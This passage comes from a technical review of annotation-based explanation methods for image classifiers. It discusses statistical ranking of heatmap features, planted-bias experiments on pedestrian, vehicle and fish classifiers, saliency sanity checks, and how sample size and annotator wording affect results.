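Someone exploring without a hypothesis may not mind a few false positives, as long as they are a small part of the list. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) compares the search for concepts in a network to genetics, where researchers screen large numbers of genes for a few that cause a disease. The standard procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k for which

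p(k) ≤ 0.05 · k / m,

where m is the number of tests. Everything up to that position passes. Say that the 300th smallest of 3,932 p-values is 0.0038, and that later ones are too large. The limit at position 300 is 0.05 × 300/3,932, which is just over 0.0038, so 300 features pass and about 15 of them are likely to be false. In a two-label table of 300 pictures, the weakest of them would have a V of about 0.17. When there are many real associations, then, this procedure is more generous than the fixed cut-off, and when there are few it is stricter. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or overlap only in certain ways, which a table full of AND and NOT columns may not satisfy.

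Later work on concepts in image classifiers includes this kind of control. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) limits the false discovery rate with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the concept variables that resemble the originals but carry no extra information about the label. The method selects a concept only if it clearly outperforms its copy. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) also controls the false discovery rate when testing which concepts matter to a fixed classifier's predictions.

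SECA's two-stage search also has a problem: it tests pairs on the same pictures it used to select their parts. A feature that passed by luck is paired with all the others, and a pair can score well because of only one of its parts. In Soilis's vehicle data, "stripe" scores 0.51 and "stripe AND tyre" scores 0.44. The pair is in the top five, although "tyre" alone isn't in the top ten, so most of the pair's score probably comes from the stripe. A combination is informative if it scores higher than each of its parts, but this one scores lower than "stripe" alone.

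*Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) describes how to avoid reusing data by searching for rules in one half and testing them in the other. With 300 vehicle pictures, a developer could explore the first 150 freely, pick ten features or combinations, and test only those ten on the remaining 150. Even with Bonferroni's correction, each would need a V of only about 0.23 in the second half to pass. However, the search has half as many pictures, so it will miss more of the weaker features.

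### Small counts and inflated scores

The chi-square p-value is an approximation that can be inaccurate when the expected counts are small. Suppose annotators named a spotted claw in four of 100 pictures labeled lobster and in none of the 200 pictures split equally between two other labels. The expected count is only 1.3 pictures per label. The chi-square test overstates the evidence in this case, because its p-value is 0.017, about half the exact probability of 0.036 that all four pictures would fall under a single label by chance.

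SciPy's documentation cites an often-quoted guideline that the observed and expected counts in every cell should be at least 5. Requiring this of observed counts would rule out "lobster claw", since nobody named one in a shark picture. The guideline makes more sense for expected counts. If the two labels are equally common, annotators must then have named a feature in at least ten pictures, and the average pedestrian combination falls short of that.

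Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. Llinares López and colleagues use it for tables with two labels. If x of N pictures have the feature and n of the N have the label, then the probability that exactly k pictures have both by chance is

C(n, k) · C(N − n, x − k) / C(N, x),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. Adding up the probabilities of the observed result and all more extreme ones gives the p-value. Neither Delft study used this test, though it would have cost them nothing in annotation time.

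Small samples also push V upwards. V can't be negative, so even a feature with no association will nearly always score a little above zero. Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, warns that the bias can be large and proposes a correction. A discussion on GitHub about effectsize, a statistics package, gives a simple version of the arithmetic. On average,

observed V² ≈ true V² + df/N,

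where df is 1 for two labels and 2 for three. With 300 pictures and two labels, the added amount is 0.003. It would raise a true score of 0.10 to about 0.115 and leave a score of 0.50 almost unchanged. With 20 pictures it is 0.05, and a feature with no association at all would typically score around 0.2. In Bergsma's simulations the correction made little difference for tables with two rows and two columns and helped most with large tables and small samples. Soilis and Balayn and colleagues can probably do without it at 300 pictures. DataEval, a tool that checks datasets for bias, uses the corrected V and flags cells with counts below 5. It describes scores of 0.1 to 0.3 as weak and anything above 0.5 as strong.

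This correction deals with a single feature. Picking the highest scores from many features also inflates them, because the feature that ranks first probably got there partly by chance. Among 3,932 independent features with no association to the label, the highest score in a sample of 300 would typically be about 0.21. The best scores from a large search therefore tend to be lower when someone repeats the study with new pictures.

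### How firm the order is

The scores are often too close to show that the first feature is more important than the fourth. Under the even split assumed above, a 95% confidence interval for long hair runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.59. Scores also vary somewhat between two sets of results in Soilis's tables, each from 300 pedestrian pictures. "Long" scores 0.50 and 0.49, "short" scores 0.44 and 0.37, and "short AND grey" scores 0.33 and 0.24.

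*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) calculates confidence intervals for the ranks themselves by comparing every pair of items. If "stripe" is clearly stronger than five features in a list of ten and can't be told apart from the other four, its rank could be anything from 1 to 5. Features that are exactly tied also get a range of ranks, which suits pairs such as "long" and "long hair".

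The intervals have to hold for all the features at once. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) explains that intervals which are each correct 95% of the time are not reliable for top features picked afterwards, because the picking favours features that scored high by chance. Simultaneous intervals remain valid whichever features the reader picks, but they can be wide. Neither paper covers Cramér's V, but one could adapt the idea by repeatedly resampling rows from the feature table, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the gap between two scores varies. For the vehicle ranking, where the top ten scores run from 0.51 down to 0.35, I would expect a few overlapping groups.

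### Correlation with brightness

SEFA's numeric table records how bright the heatmap is inside each box, so it needs a different statistic. Soilis uses the point-biserial correlation, an ordinary correlation between a number and a two-way label:

r = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) · √(n₀n₁/n) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² )

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the feature's average brightness under the two labels, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of pictures with each label, and n is the total. The sum runs over all the pictures. Unlike V, r has a sign. In Soilis's results, long hair scores −0.50 and short hair 0.45, so the two features are associated with opposite labels.

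If the values are only 0s and 1s, r equals V apart from the sign, so any difference between the two rankings comes from the brightness values or from Yates' correction. That difference doesn't reliably show which features the heatmap marked most strongly, because r ignores a feature's overall level of brightness; multiplying every brightness value in a column by ten leaves r unchanged. A faint feature can therefore rank as high as a bright one if it is consistently faint under one label and missing under the other. "Shark head" had an average brightness of 0.021 in shark pictures and 0 in lobster pictures, while "long AND grey" had 0.149 under one label and 0.006 under the other, yet their correlations were −0.43 and −0.42.

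The statistic works only for two labels, so Soilis had to leave out the tench pictures to make that comparison. He suggests treating correlations of about 0.15 or less as noise. With 300 pictures, a correlation of 0.15 has a p-value near 0.009, so about 12 of 1,265 unrelated features would exceed this limit by chance. The limit is looser than a V of 0.2.

### Association rules

An association rule has the form "if X, then Y". The method comes from the study of shopping baskets, where a rule might state that 90% of customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk. In SEFA and SECA, X is a set of semantic features and Y a predicted label. The rule's support is the share of all pictures that have both X and Y. Its confidence is the share of pictures with X that also have Y. Confidence is high for almost any feature when the label itself is common, so Soilis ranks the rules by lift, which corrects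 for that:

lift = P(Y given X) / P(Y)

A lift of 1 means no association. In the worked example, the classifier labeled 77 of the 85 pictures with long hair as female, so the confidence is 0.91. Since it labeled half of all pictures as female, the lift is 1.81.

The Apriori algorithm finds the rules efficiently. It first collects the single features that appear often enough with a label, then builds pairs from those, then triples from the pairs. No set can be more common than its parts, so Apriori can skip any set with a rare member without missing a common one. It would also find part of the earlier stripe-and-light pattern, where "stripe AND light" would have a support of 0.25 and a lift of 2. SECA's statistical search misses this pattern because neither feature is associated with the label by itself.

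Lift has the opposite fault to V, because it measures how exclusive a feature is to a label and ignores how common the feature is. Any feature that appears under only one label gets the highest possible lift for that label, 1/P(Y). In the fish data, the top 20 rules all had a lift of 3.19, including "trout body" (the annotators' name for the tench's body), with a support of 0.25, and "trout head AND fingers", with a support of only 0.1. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) covers leverage alongside lift. Leverage is a difference, P(X and Y) − P(X)P(Y), instead of a ratio. It would be about 0.17 for the first of these rules and 0.07 for the second.

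To fix this, Soilis dropped rules with a support below 0.2. Nine of the top ten features then matched those from the statistical tests, but their order still meant very little. Four tench features came first with 3.19, followed by three lobster features with 3.13, "orange" with 2.9 and two shark features with 2.73. If 3.19, 3.13 and 2.73 are the highest possible values for their labels, the labels must make up 31%, 32% and 37% of the sample, which adds up to 100%. So the tench features came first because the sample contained slightly fewer pictures labelled tench.

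A single annotation error can also change a feature's rank. In one of the pedestrian experiments, annotators recorded a feature in 74 female pictures and, by mistake, in one male picture. This lowered its lift from 2 to 1.97 and put it in 11th place, behind features recorded in only one class. Its V was 0.72, which one wrong entry would hardly have affected.

The rules are still useful for finding combinations that nobody thought to test. In the pedestrian data, the top rule was "long AND grey AND black", with a lift of 1.75, compared with 1.69 for "long" alone. I wouldn't read much into such a small gain from a longer and rarer description. The rules and the statistical tests shared eight of their top ten pedestrian features. Both use the same table, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the annotators described the pictures correctly, or whether the classifier uses a feature or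 that feature only appears alongside one it uses.

### Decision trees

A decision tree predicts the label through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that leaves the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A common measure of impurity, and the default in the software Soilis used, is the Gini index:

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of pictures in the group with label k. With 150 female and 150 male predictions, G starts at 0.5. Asking about long hair splits the pictures into groups of 85 and 215, with a size-weighted average impurity of 0.37. The reduction is 0.13, which is half of V² (0.26). This relation holds whenever there are two equally common labels, so the tree's first split is always on the feature with the highest V among the available columns. This is why "long" heads both lists for the pedestrians and "stripe"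 heads both lists for the vehicles.

Further down, the tree differs from the ranking because each later question applies only to the pictures in one branch. A feature's importance score is the sum of the reductions it produces. For the pedestrians, "long" had an importance of 0.275, followed by "road" at 0.058 and "car" at 0.045. "Short" scored only 0.035, although its V was 0.37. Once the tree has separated out the long-haired pedestrians, knowing that someone has short hair adds little. A feature can therefore have low importance because the tree has already split on a related one.

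The table is also too small for a deep tree. Soilis used 78 columns and 300 rows, and after five questions the average branch holds only nine pictures. With so many columns to choose from, the algorithm can usually find a question that divides nine pictures neatly, and it could do so fairly often even if the labels were shuffled. One branch of the pedestrian tree ended in four pictures labelled female, in which annotators had named a road but no long hair, ear, background or black. Soilis suggests that the road may be an unusual cue for the female label, but four pictures are very little evidence.

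Balayn and colleagues quote the matching rule for pictures without a road, which gives the label "male" with 96% accuracy. The rule covers 25 of the 300 pictures, which the algorithm had also used to build the tree. They recognise the overfitting, noting that background features appeared as important as the ear and neck, which the other analyses had ranked higher. They advise taking single features only from the first levels of the tree and keeping only rules that are both accurate and reasonably common. Testing the rules on new pictures would be a better check, but this rule applies to one picture in twelve, so finding another 25 cases would mean annotating about 300 more pictures.

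## Experiments with planted biases

Checking an explanation of a classifier requires knowing which features the classifier uses, and nobody has a list of these for a trained network. The photographs' labels don't help, because they give the right answer but not how the network reaches it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". One is the features responsible for the correct label, and the other is the features that influence the model's prediction, however undesirable they are. An explanation has to match the second, so if a classifier recognises ambulances by the blue sky, "blue sky" is the correct explanation.

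Experimenters can partly check an explanation by planting a bias in the training pictures. They add a regularity so easy to exploit that the classifier will almost certainly learn it, then see whether the explanation includes it. Soilis first did this to choose between kinds of heatmap. In one version of the pedestrian collection he put a square in the bottom right corner of every female picture, in another he drew a horizontal line across the top, and in a third he turned the female pictures greyscale. Classifiers trained on these versions reached a test accuracy above 99.84%. SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME all marked the square and the line to some extent. He also counted the greyscale test as a success because the maps highlighted black, grey and white pixels, but any heatmap would have passed this test because greyscale pictures contain only such pixels.

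### Four text stamps

For the main tests, Soilis printed a date on every pedestrian picture, sometimes with a time or the name of a city. He made four versions of the collection, each with a different rule linking the text to the person's gender, and fine-tuned an Inception-V3 network on each. All four reached at least 98.98% test accuracy. He then had 200 test pictures per version annotated and ran the usual tests. "Datetime" in this table means a date followed by a time.

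| Version | Female pictures | Male pictures | Planted features found, with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | date | datetime | hour 0.93, minute 0.93 |
| Colour | white date | yellow date | yellow year 0.96, yellow 0.94, white 0.83 |
| City | half date, half datetime with city | half datetime, half date with city | city AND NOT hour 0.46, city AND hour 0.45 |
| Colour and type | half white date, half yellow datetime | half yellow date, half white datetime | yellow hour 0.60, white minute 0.53 |

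Each rule needs a different kind of column. The first needs only an element, and the second needs only an attribute. In the city version, half the pictures of each gender have a city name and half have a time, so only a combination can separate the genders, not "city" or "hour" alone. In the last version, hours are equally common in both genders, as are yellow stamps, and the useful feature is the pair "yellow hour".

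The scores in the last two rows could not have come close to 0.93, because a feature that appears in half the pictures with one label and in none with the other has a V of 0.58. "Yellow hour" reached that maximum, allowing for an uneven sample. "City AND hour" scored only 0.45, which means that annotators named both features in about a third of the female pictures, although half of those pictures had both.

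The city rule is also the kind of pattern that SECA's exploratory search should miss, because that search builds AND columns only from features that pass the test alone. Soilis avoided the problem by testing all the two-part combinations. Balayn and colleagues report success on the city version too, with "NOT city AND NOT minute" ranked first at 0.50. Either the single features passed because the sample was uneven, or they tested every combination here as well. They don't say which, so their result doesn't show that the exploratory search can find such a rule.

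### What the stamps revealed about the heatmaps

In the first version, Soilis expected the table to describe both stamps, the datetime on male pictures and the date on female ones. The datetime appeared clearly, but on the female pictures the heatmap often left the date dark and highlighted the spot where the time would be in a male picture. He infers, plausibly, that the classifier had learned to check whether a time was there. Annotators can't name a missing time, so they have to write down whatever is in that spot, such as a shirt or the background.

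Soilis takes the feature "day", with a V of 0.24, as the trace of the female stamp, but it was probably more common under the male label. "Minute AND day" scores 0.63, and since female pictures had no minutes, annotators must have named the day in at least 57% of the male ones. For "day" to score only 0.24, they must have named it in either about a third or about 80% of the female pictures. The lower figure fits his remark that the heatmaps often missed the date. If that figure is right, no positive feature described the female pictures.

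Adding NOT columns put "NOT hour" and "NOT minute" at the top with a score of 0.93, and Soilis presents this as the way to expose the rule. These columns necessarily score the same as "hour" and "minute", so they only add a convenient wording for the female side of the rule, which a reader could also get from the rates under each label. Balayn and colleagues write that the hour and minute features went with the female class, although they also say that the datetimes were on the male pictures. This mistake is easy to overlook because the score has no sign.

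Other features entered the ranking because they were near the text. Balayn and colleagues attribute the coat mentioned earlier, which comes from the city version, to its position beside the stamp. Position alone can't explain it, because annotators named a coat much more often in the pictures of women. Either women wore more of the coats, or the heatmap extended beyond the stamp more often in their pictures.

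Balayn and colleagues also write that the possibly irrelevant features always scored below 0.2, but Soilis's full results contradict this. In the colour version, "shirt" scored 0.62, higher than any planted feature in the city version or the version that crossed colour with type. He doesn't discuss this score. The heatmap may have extended from the stamp onto the shirt, or the classifier may have used the contrast between the two. A developer who didn't know about the stamps would have seen "shirt" high in the list and had no reason to doubt it. But "yellow" would still have ranked well above it, so the developer would also have found the real problem.

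### Pedestrians seen from behind, and sharks in the sea

A printed stamp is an artificial cue, so Soilis also built a bias out of ordinary photographs. The pedestrian collection records which way each person is facing. He kept only men seen from the front and women seen from behind, trained a classifier on them, and had 300 pictures annotated. The ranking changed in the expected direction:

| Feature | Goes with | V, ordinary pictures | V, orientation bias |
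|---|---|---|---|
| hair | female | not significant | 0.71 |
| long hair | female | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| neck | male | about 0.2 | 0.61 |
| cheek | male | not in the top ten | 0.48 |

Balayn and colleagues also list the jaw and nose for men, and "hair AND NOT nose" for women. The facial features are weak evidence that the method works. A photograph taken from behind shows no cheek or nose, so annotators would have found these features only on men even if the heatmap had highlighted patches at random. Hair is more informative because it is visible from both the front and the back. Annotators named it far more often for women, which suggests that the heatmap highlighted it more often in their photographs, though hair also fills more of a picture taken from behind.

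The photographs in the fish task were already biased. ImageNet's great white sharks are in the sea, its lobsters are mostly on plates, and its tench are usually in an angler's hands. Soilis compared the original Inception-V3, which chooses among 1,000 classes, with a copy that he trained further on only these three classes. The reasoning is that blue water is enough to identify a shark when the only alternatives are a lobster and a tench, but not when whales and ships are also possible answers.

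After the extra training, "water" scored 0.70, "face" 0.65, "grass" 0.58, "trees" 0.47 and "plate" 0.35. Balayn and colleagues say that the original classifier's results included no such background features, but their table lists "water" at 0.60 and "white plate" at 0.31 for that classifier, so those two scores changed little. If annotators named water only in shark pictures, the water scores correspond to 46% of those pictures for the original classifier and 59% for the retrained one. Two separate samples of about 100 sharks would produce that gap by chance roughly one time in 17. The face, grass and trees are better evidence of a change, since they appear only in the retrained classifier's list. The tench's body and the lobster's claw stayed at the top of both lists, so the retrained classifier seems to have added the background to the features it already used.

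Soilis also compared two different networks on the fish pictures, with no planted bias. Inception-V3 labelled 88% of them correctly and VGG16 81%. The networks shared seven of their top ten features, in a different order. "Tench head" was tenth for Inception-V3 and seventeenth for VGG16, while "shark head" was in the top ten only for VGG16. Sampling noise explains some of these differences, but not all. "Tench body" scored between 0.84 and 0.86 across three sets of results for Inception-V3, and 0.99 for VGG16. So the table does change with the network, but it is impossible to tell whether it changes correctly, because nobody knows how the two networks really differ.

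### Did the classifiers learn the planted rule?

Both studies infer from high accuracy that a classifier learned the bias, though Balayn and colleagues hedge this by writing that the model fits the data "probably thanks to the bias". High accuracy is often a poor guide to what a classifier uses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that test pictures often contain the same accidental regularities as the training ones, so a classifier that depends on them still scores well.

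That warning applies less to the stamps, because the same network reached only 76.25% on the pedestrian pictures without text. The stamps were the main thing that changed, so the rise to 99% must come from them. The accuracy doesn't show which property of a stamp the classifier uses. A datetime is longer than a date, so a network could tell them apart by detecting white strokes in one corner, without any concept of an hour. The accuracy also doesn't show that the classifier stopped using hair.

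The inference is weaker in the other experiments. The classifier trained on the orientation bias was right 90% of the time, but a perfect front-or-back rule would have classified the other 10% correctly too. In the fish task, accuracy rose from 88% to 98%, but choosing among three classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and a classifier that looked only at claws and fins might have improved just as much.

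A simple direct check would have been to replace the datetime on a male picture with a plain date and see whether the prediction changed to female. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a similar check for sound recordings. The researchers planted a background sound in the training recordings for one class, then tested the same classifier on recordings with and without that sound. The test recordings for all the other classes stayed identical, so any difference in performance came from the planted sound. They first established that the classifier had learned the shortcut, and only then scored the explanation on whether it identified the shortcut.

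Another problem is that the annotators, Soilis and the PhD candidate supervising his thesis, both knew about the stamps. The first rule was visible because they labelled the parts of a stamp "hour", "minute" and "day". Someone who didn't know about the stamps might have labelled both kinds "text" or "numbers", and the association would have disappeared. The experiments therefore show that the table can express the rule when the annotators choose the right level of detail, which is easier if they already know the rule.

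The tasks were also simple in ways that favour the method, with two or three classes and text rules that had no exceptions. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. Delzer and Bender planted very strong regularities with a few exceptions among the pictures, and found that Spectral Relevance Analysis, an automated method for grouping heatmaps, struggled when those exceptions were rare or the features complex.

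### Testing the heatmaps themselves

Annotators can describe only what the heatmap highlights, so independent tests of SmoothGrad are directly relevant to SEFA and SECA. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

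Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Plain gradients passed, and SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when the network had learned shuffled labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also counts SmoothGrad as passing the test with random weights, but notes that its map becomes a noisy outline of the object's edges, not pure noise. An annotator could still name things in such an outline. Soilis cites these tests as one of his reasons for choosing SmoothGrad. Passing them is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

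Yang and Kim (2019) set a harder test in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every object appearing equally often in every scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, both on the same 100,000 pictures. To check what each network used, they removed the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, the level of chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly from 94% to 95.5%. A good heatmap should mark the dog much more strongly for the object network than for the scene network. Some of the methods they tested tended to give too much weight to the unimportant object. Soilis took the idea of planting biases partly from this work, but made his own pictures because Yang and Kim's design tests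 only single features.

False alarms of this kind are the main concern for a feature table. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured them with three planted cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They first confirmed that a classifier relied on a cue by adding it to pictures that didn't have it. For a cue planted in class j, their "spurious score" is

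P( prediction with the cue added = j, given that the prediction without it ≠ j ).

If adding the tag changes 900 of 1,000 such predictions to class j, the score is 0.9. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85 and as ignoring it if its score was below 0.1. For pictures containing the tag, they then compared each SmoothGrad map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

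| Task | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

In the knee and dog images, SmoothGrad marked the tag almost as clearly for the classifier that ignored it as for the one that used it. Someone looking at these maps would conclude that both classifiers used the tag.

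The Delft experiments have no control for this. Suppose someone ran the ordinary pedestrian classifier, trained on pictures without stamps, on the pictures from the first version. Suppose it ignored the stamps and still got 76% right, and the heatmap highlighted the hour as often as before, in about 93% of the male pictures. Most pictures labelled male would be of men, and so would have an hour on them. "Hour" would then score about 0.49, higher than anything Soilis found in the city version, even though the classifier made no use of it. If the heatmap highlighted the hour only half as often, the score would still be 0.29, above the usual cut-off of 0.2.

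This means that a high V in these experiments shows less about the method than it seems to, because the cue, the true gender and the prediction were all correlated. The result for the stamps still stands, because the jump in accuracy is separate evidence that the classifiers used them. A fair test would also include classifiers that ignore the cue, and count how often the table lists it anyway. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) uses a suitable design, adding a bright pixel to the corner of one class's pictures, but only at test time. The classifier could not have learned from the pixel, so an explanation that features it is likely to be wrong.

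Methods that test a concept inside the network had fewer false alarms in the 2022 experiments. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, and didn't report them for classifiers that ignored them. But TCAV represents a concept by training a small classifier on the network's internal activity, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such a classifier can be highly accurate while depending heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. A detector for "stripe" might respond to white metal panels.

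### Cues that nobody expects

The trained annotators who described the stamps knew what to look for, but auditors in practice usually don't. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around that situation. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Without the warning, no type of explanation led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifiers. The median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. With the warning, only the participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

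*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a more hopeful reply that proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the cue. According to its subtitle, some "may be effective". Part of the difficulty in the study it replies to is that a heatmap can mark a tag only in a picture that has one, so a user has to come across those pictures by chance. A feature table helps with this, because annotators describe a few hundred random pictures. In 300 pictures, a cue present in 10% of images would appear about 30 times, while one present in 1% would appear about three times and probably never reach the ranking.

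The table is less likely to help with a cue that has no obvious name or location. The heatmap methods in the 2022 study, including SmoothGrad, did poorly on the blurred background, and so did TCAV, even when users knew to test for it. An annotator would have to notice that the highlighted part of a background was blurred and think to write that down. None of the stamp experiments posed this problem, since text is easy to see and name.

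Mistakes in naming features can also hide a real cue. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a study of explanations for microscope-slide classifiers, simulated this with one concept that determined the label and a varying number that didn't. The true concept usually did not rank first when its scores were only moderately accurate (ranking a slide with the concept above one without it 75% of the time) and at least 15 false concepts tended to appear alongside it. Its average reciprocal rank fell to 0.3 or below, where 1 means first and 0.33 means third. The simulated method differs from SEFA's, but the same problem could arise in a pedestrian table with 78 elements and attributes, especially when the annotators are strangers who haven't agreed on terms.

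## Effects of sample size, wording and annotator

Two teams could apply the method to the same classifier and get different rankings because they sampled different images or described them in different words. Soilis measured how much the choice of images matters. Balayn and colleagues describe the same experiment with a stricter sampling procedure. They also compared coarse wording with fine wording, and paid workers with trained annotators. Models that can describe images have since become a plausible replacement for both groups.

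### How many pictures the method needs

Soilis used four classifiers: one for pedestrians, one for vehicles and two for fish, one of which he had trained further on only the three fish classes. For each classifier, a trained annotator described the bright areas in 800 pictures. Soilis picked 400 of these at random and ran the usual tests on them. He used the features that passed, with their Cramér's V, as the reference. He then drew samples of 20 to 400 pictures, in steps of ten, and compared the features from each sample with the reference. He repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

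Recall is the share of the reference features that a sample also finds. Precision is the share of the sample's features that are in the reference. The mean absolute error is the average gap between a feature's V in the sample and its V in the reference.

With about 100 pictures, Soilis found nearly all the features with a V above 0.4. Features between 0.2 and 0.4 needed about 300 pictures, and those below 0.2 were still unreliable at 400. Because so many features were weak, overall recall with 400 pictures was only about 0.6 for the pedestrian classifier and 0.8 for the other three. Balayn and colleagues report a similar pattern. For features above 0.2, their recall was at least 0.9 with 200 pictures and close to 1 with 300.

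Nearly the same thresholds follow from the chi-square test alone. With two labels, the chance that a feature passes the 0.05 limit is roughly

P(pass) ≈ Φ(V√N − 1.96),

where V is the feature's true score, N is the number of pictures, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives:

| True V | 100 pictures | 200 pictures | 300 pictures | 400 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
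| 0.1 | 17% | 29% | 41% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 81% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A feature with a true V of 0.1 passes in only about half of all samples of 400, so a second sample of the same size will often give a different result about whether it belongs in the reference. The experiment mostly confirms that the annotated pictures behave like a random sample. Users with two labels can therefore estimate how many pictures they need without first annotating 800.

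Precision fell as the samples grew. With a small sample, only strong features pass the test, and these are almost always in the reference. With a larger sample, weak features also pass, and these may be missing from the reference.

Precision differed between the two studies. Soilis reports about 0.7 for the pedestrian classifier and 0.8 for the others. Balayn and colleagues report that precision fell from 1 with the smallest samples to 0.93 with 200 pictures and 0.9 with 300, with similar curves across tasks. Soilis drew samples from all 800 pictures, so about 150 pictures in a sample of 300 were also in the reference. Balayn and colleagues drew only from the 400 pictures outside the reference. The overlap should have made Soilis's samples agree better with the reference and given him the higher precision, but his was lower.

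The difference may arise because Soilis tested every two-part combination, and most of these are rare and weak. SECA builds combinations only from features that pass alone, which leaves fewer weak ones that could go unmatched. The gap has little effect on the published rankings, because most of the unmatched features score below 0.2, the cutoff in both studies. Without those features, Balayn and colleagues' precision stays above 0.9 at every sample size.

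The scores stabilise with fairly few pictures. Balayn and colleagues report an average error of 0.2 with 20 pictures and 0.026 with 300. An error of 0.026 can still change how features rank, since the second to fifth features for the original fish classifier score 0.86, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80.

Soilis had expected tasks with more classes or more varied pictures to need more annotation. The vehicle task produced 103 different elements and attributes, compared with 68 for the pedestrian task, but it needed no more pictures. He suggests that vehicle features appear together more often, which gives the tests more cases of each combination. The fish task has a third class, but many of its features, such as the lobster's claw, appear under only one label and are easy to detect. These explanations are plausible, though he arrived at them after seeing the results.

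No task had more than three classes, so 300 pictures included about 100 or more per class. If a classifier with 100 classes also needed 100 pictures per class, someone would have to describe 10,000 pictures. A trained annotator takes three to five hours to describe 300, so this would take roughly 100 to 170 hours.

High recall in this experiment shows only that the method is consistent, because the reference and the samples share the same classifier, kind of heatmap and annotator. A mistaken habit, such as writing "long hair" for any highlighted patch of hair, would appear in every large sample with a steady score, so Soilis is too generous in calling the reference a "ground truth". The ten repeats also reshuffle the same 800 pictures, so they probably understate how much the results would vary with new ones.

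### How finely to name things

Balayn and colleagues compared three levels of detail, using the fish classifier that had received extra training. At the coarse level, any part of a lobster counts as "lobster" and everything else as "background". The medium level separates the lobster's parts and sorts the background into broad groups, such as food. The fine level has separate labels for individual background items, such as rice or a tomato.

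| Level | Some of the highest-ranking features, with V |
|---|---|
| Coarse | lobster 0.95, tench 0.92, lobster AND background 0.89, shark 0.83 |
| Medium | tench body 0.89, lobster claw 0.85, blue water 0.75, beige human body part 0.63, food 0.46 |
| Fine | tench body 0.90, lobster claw 0.83, water 0.70, face 0.65, grass 0.58 |

The coarse scores were almost bound to be high. This classifier is right about 98% of the time, so nearly every picture it labels "lobster" contains a lobster, and the annotator uses the term "lobster" whenever the heatmap touches any part of the animal. A developer would learn that the heatmaps cover both animals and backgrounds, but Balayn and colleagues point out that the developer wouldn't know which photographs to add or whether the background was a problem, since it may be reasonable to expect a shark in water.

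They consider the medium level, which distinguishes a claw from the food around it, sufficient for checking whether a classifier works in a generally sensible way. The fine level is better for fixing the classifier. For example, it shows that the face is the human body part, and the shirt the piece of clothing, most strongly associated with the tench. A developer could then collect photographs of tench without anglers.

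Balayn and colleagues recommend annotating fine details and then merging columns with OR for an overview. This is sensible because software can merge "fin" and "head" into "shark" later but can't split "shark" into parts that nobody recorded. In their example, the separate shark features score about 0.65 or less, and the merged feature scores 0.83. If these features appear only in pictures labelled "shark", scores of 0.65 and 0.83 mean that they appear in about 52% and 77% of those pictures. The merged feature is more common because some heatmaps highlight the fin and others the head.

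They take the merged score, which exceeds the background's 0.74, as a sign that the classifier may be working correctly. That comparison depends on how much the user merges the features of the shark and of the background. Merging features that go with the same label usually raises their score, so a user who combined every shark part but left the sea in several pieces would make the shark look more important than the sea.

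Balayn and colleagues merged the colours into seven main ones and, separately, into light and dark, but these less detailed attributes didn't change their interpretation of the classifiers. They suggest that people can easily name only a few colours, and that software reading the pixel values might distinguish shades that matter to a classifier.

### Paid workers and trained annotators

Balayn and colleagues then compared the features from paid workers with those from trained annotators on the same fish task, using the trained annotators' features as the reference. Software counted two terms as the same if their word embeddings were similar enough.

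| Level of the trained annotators' terms | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

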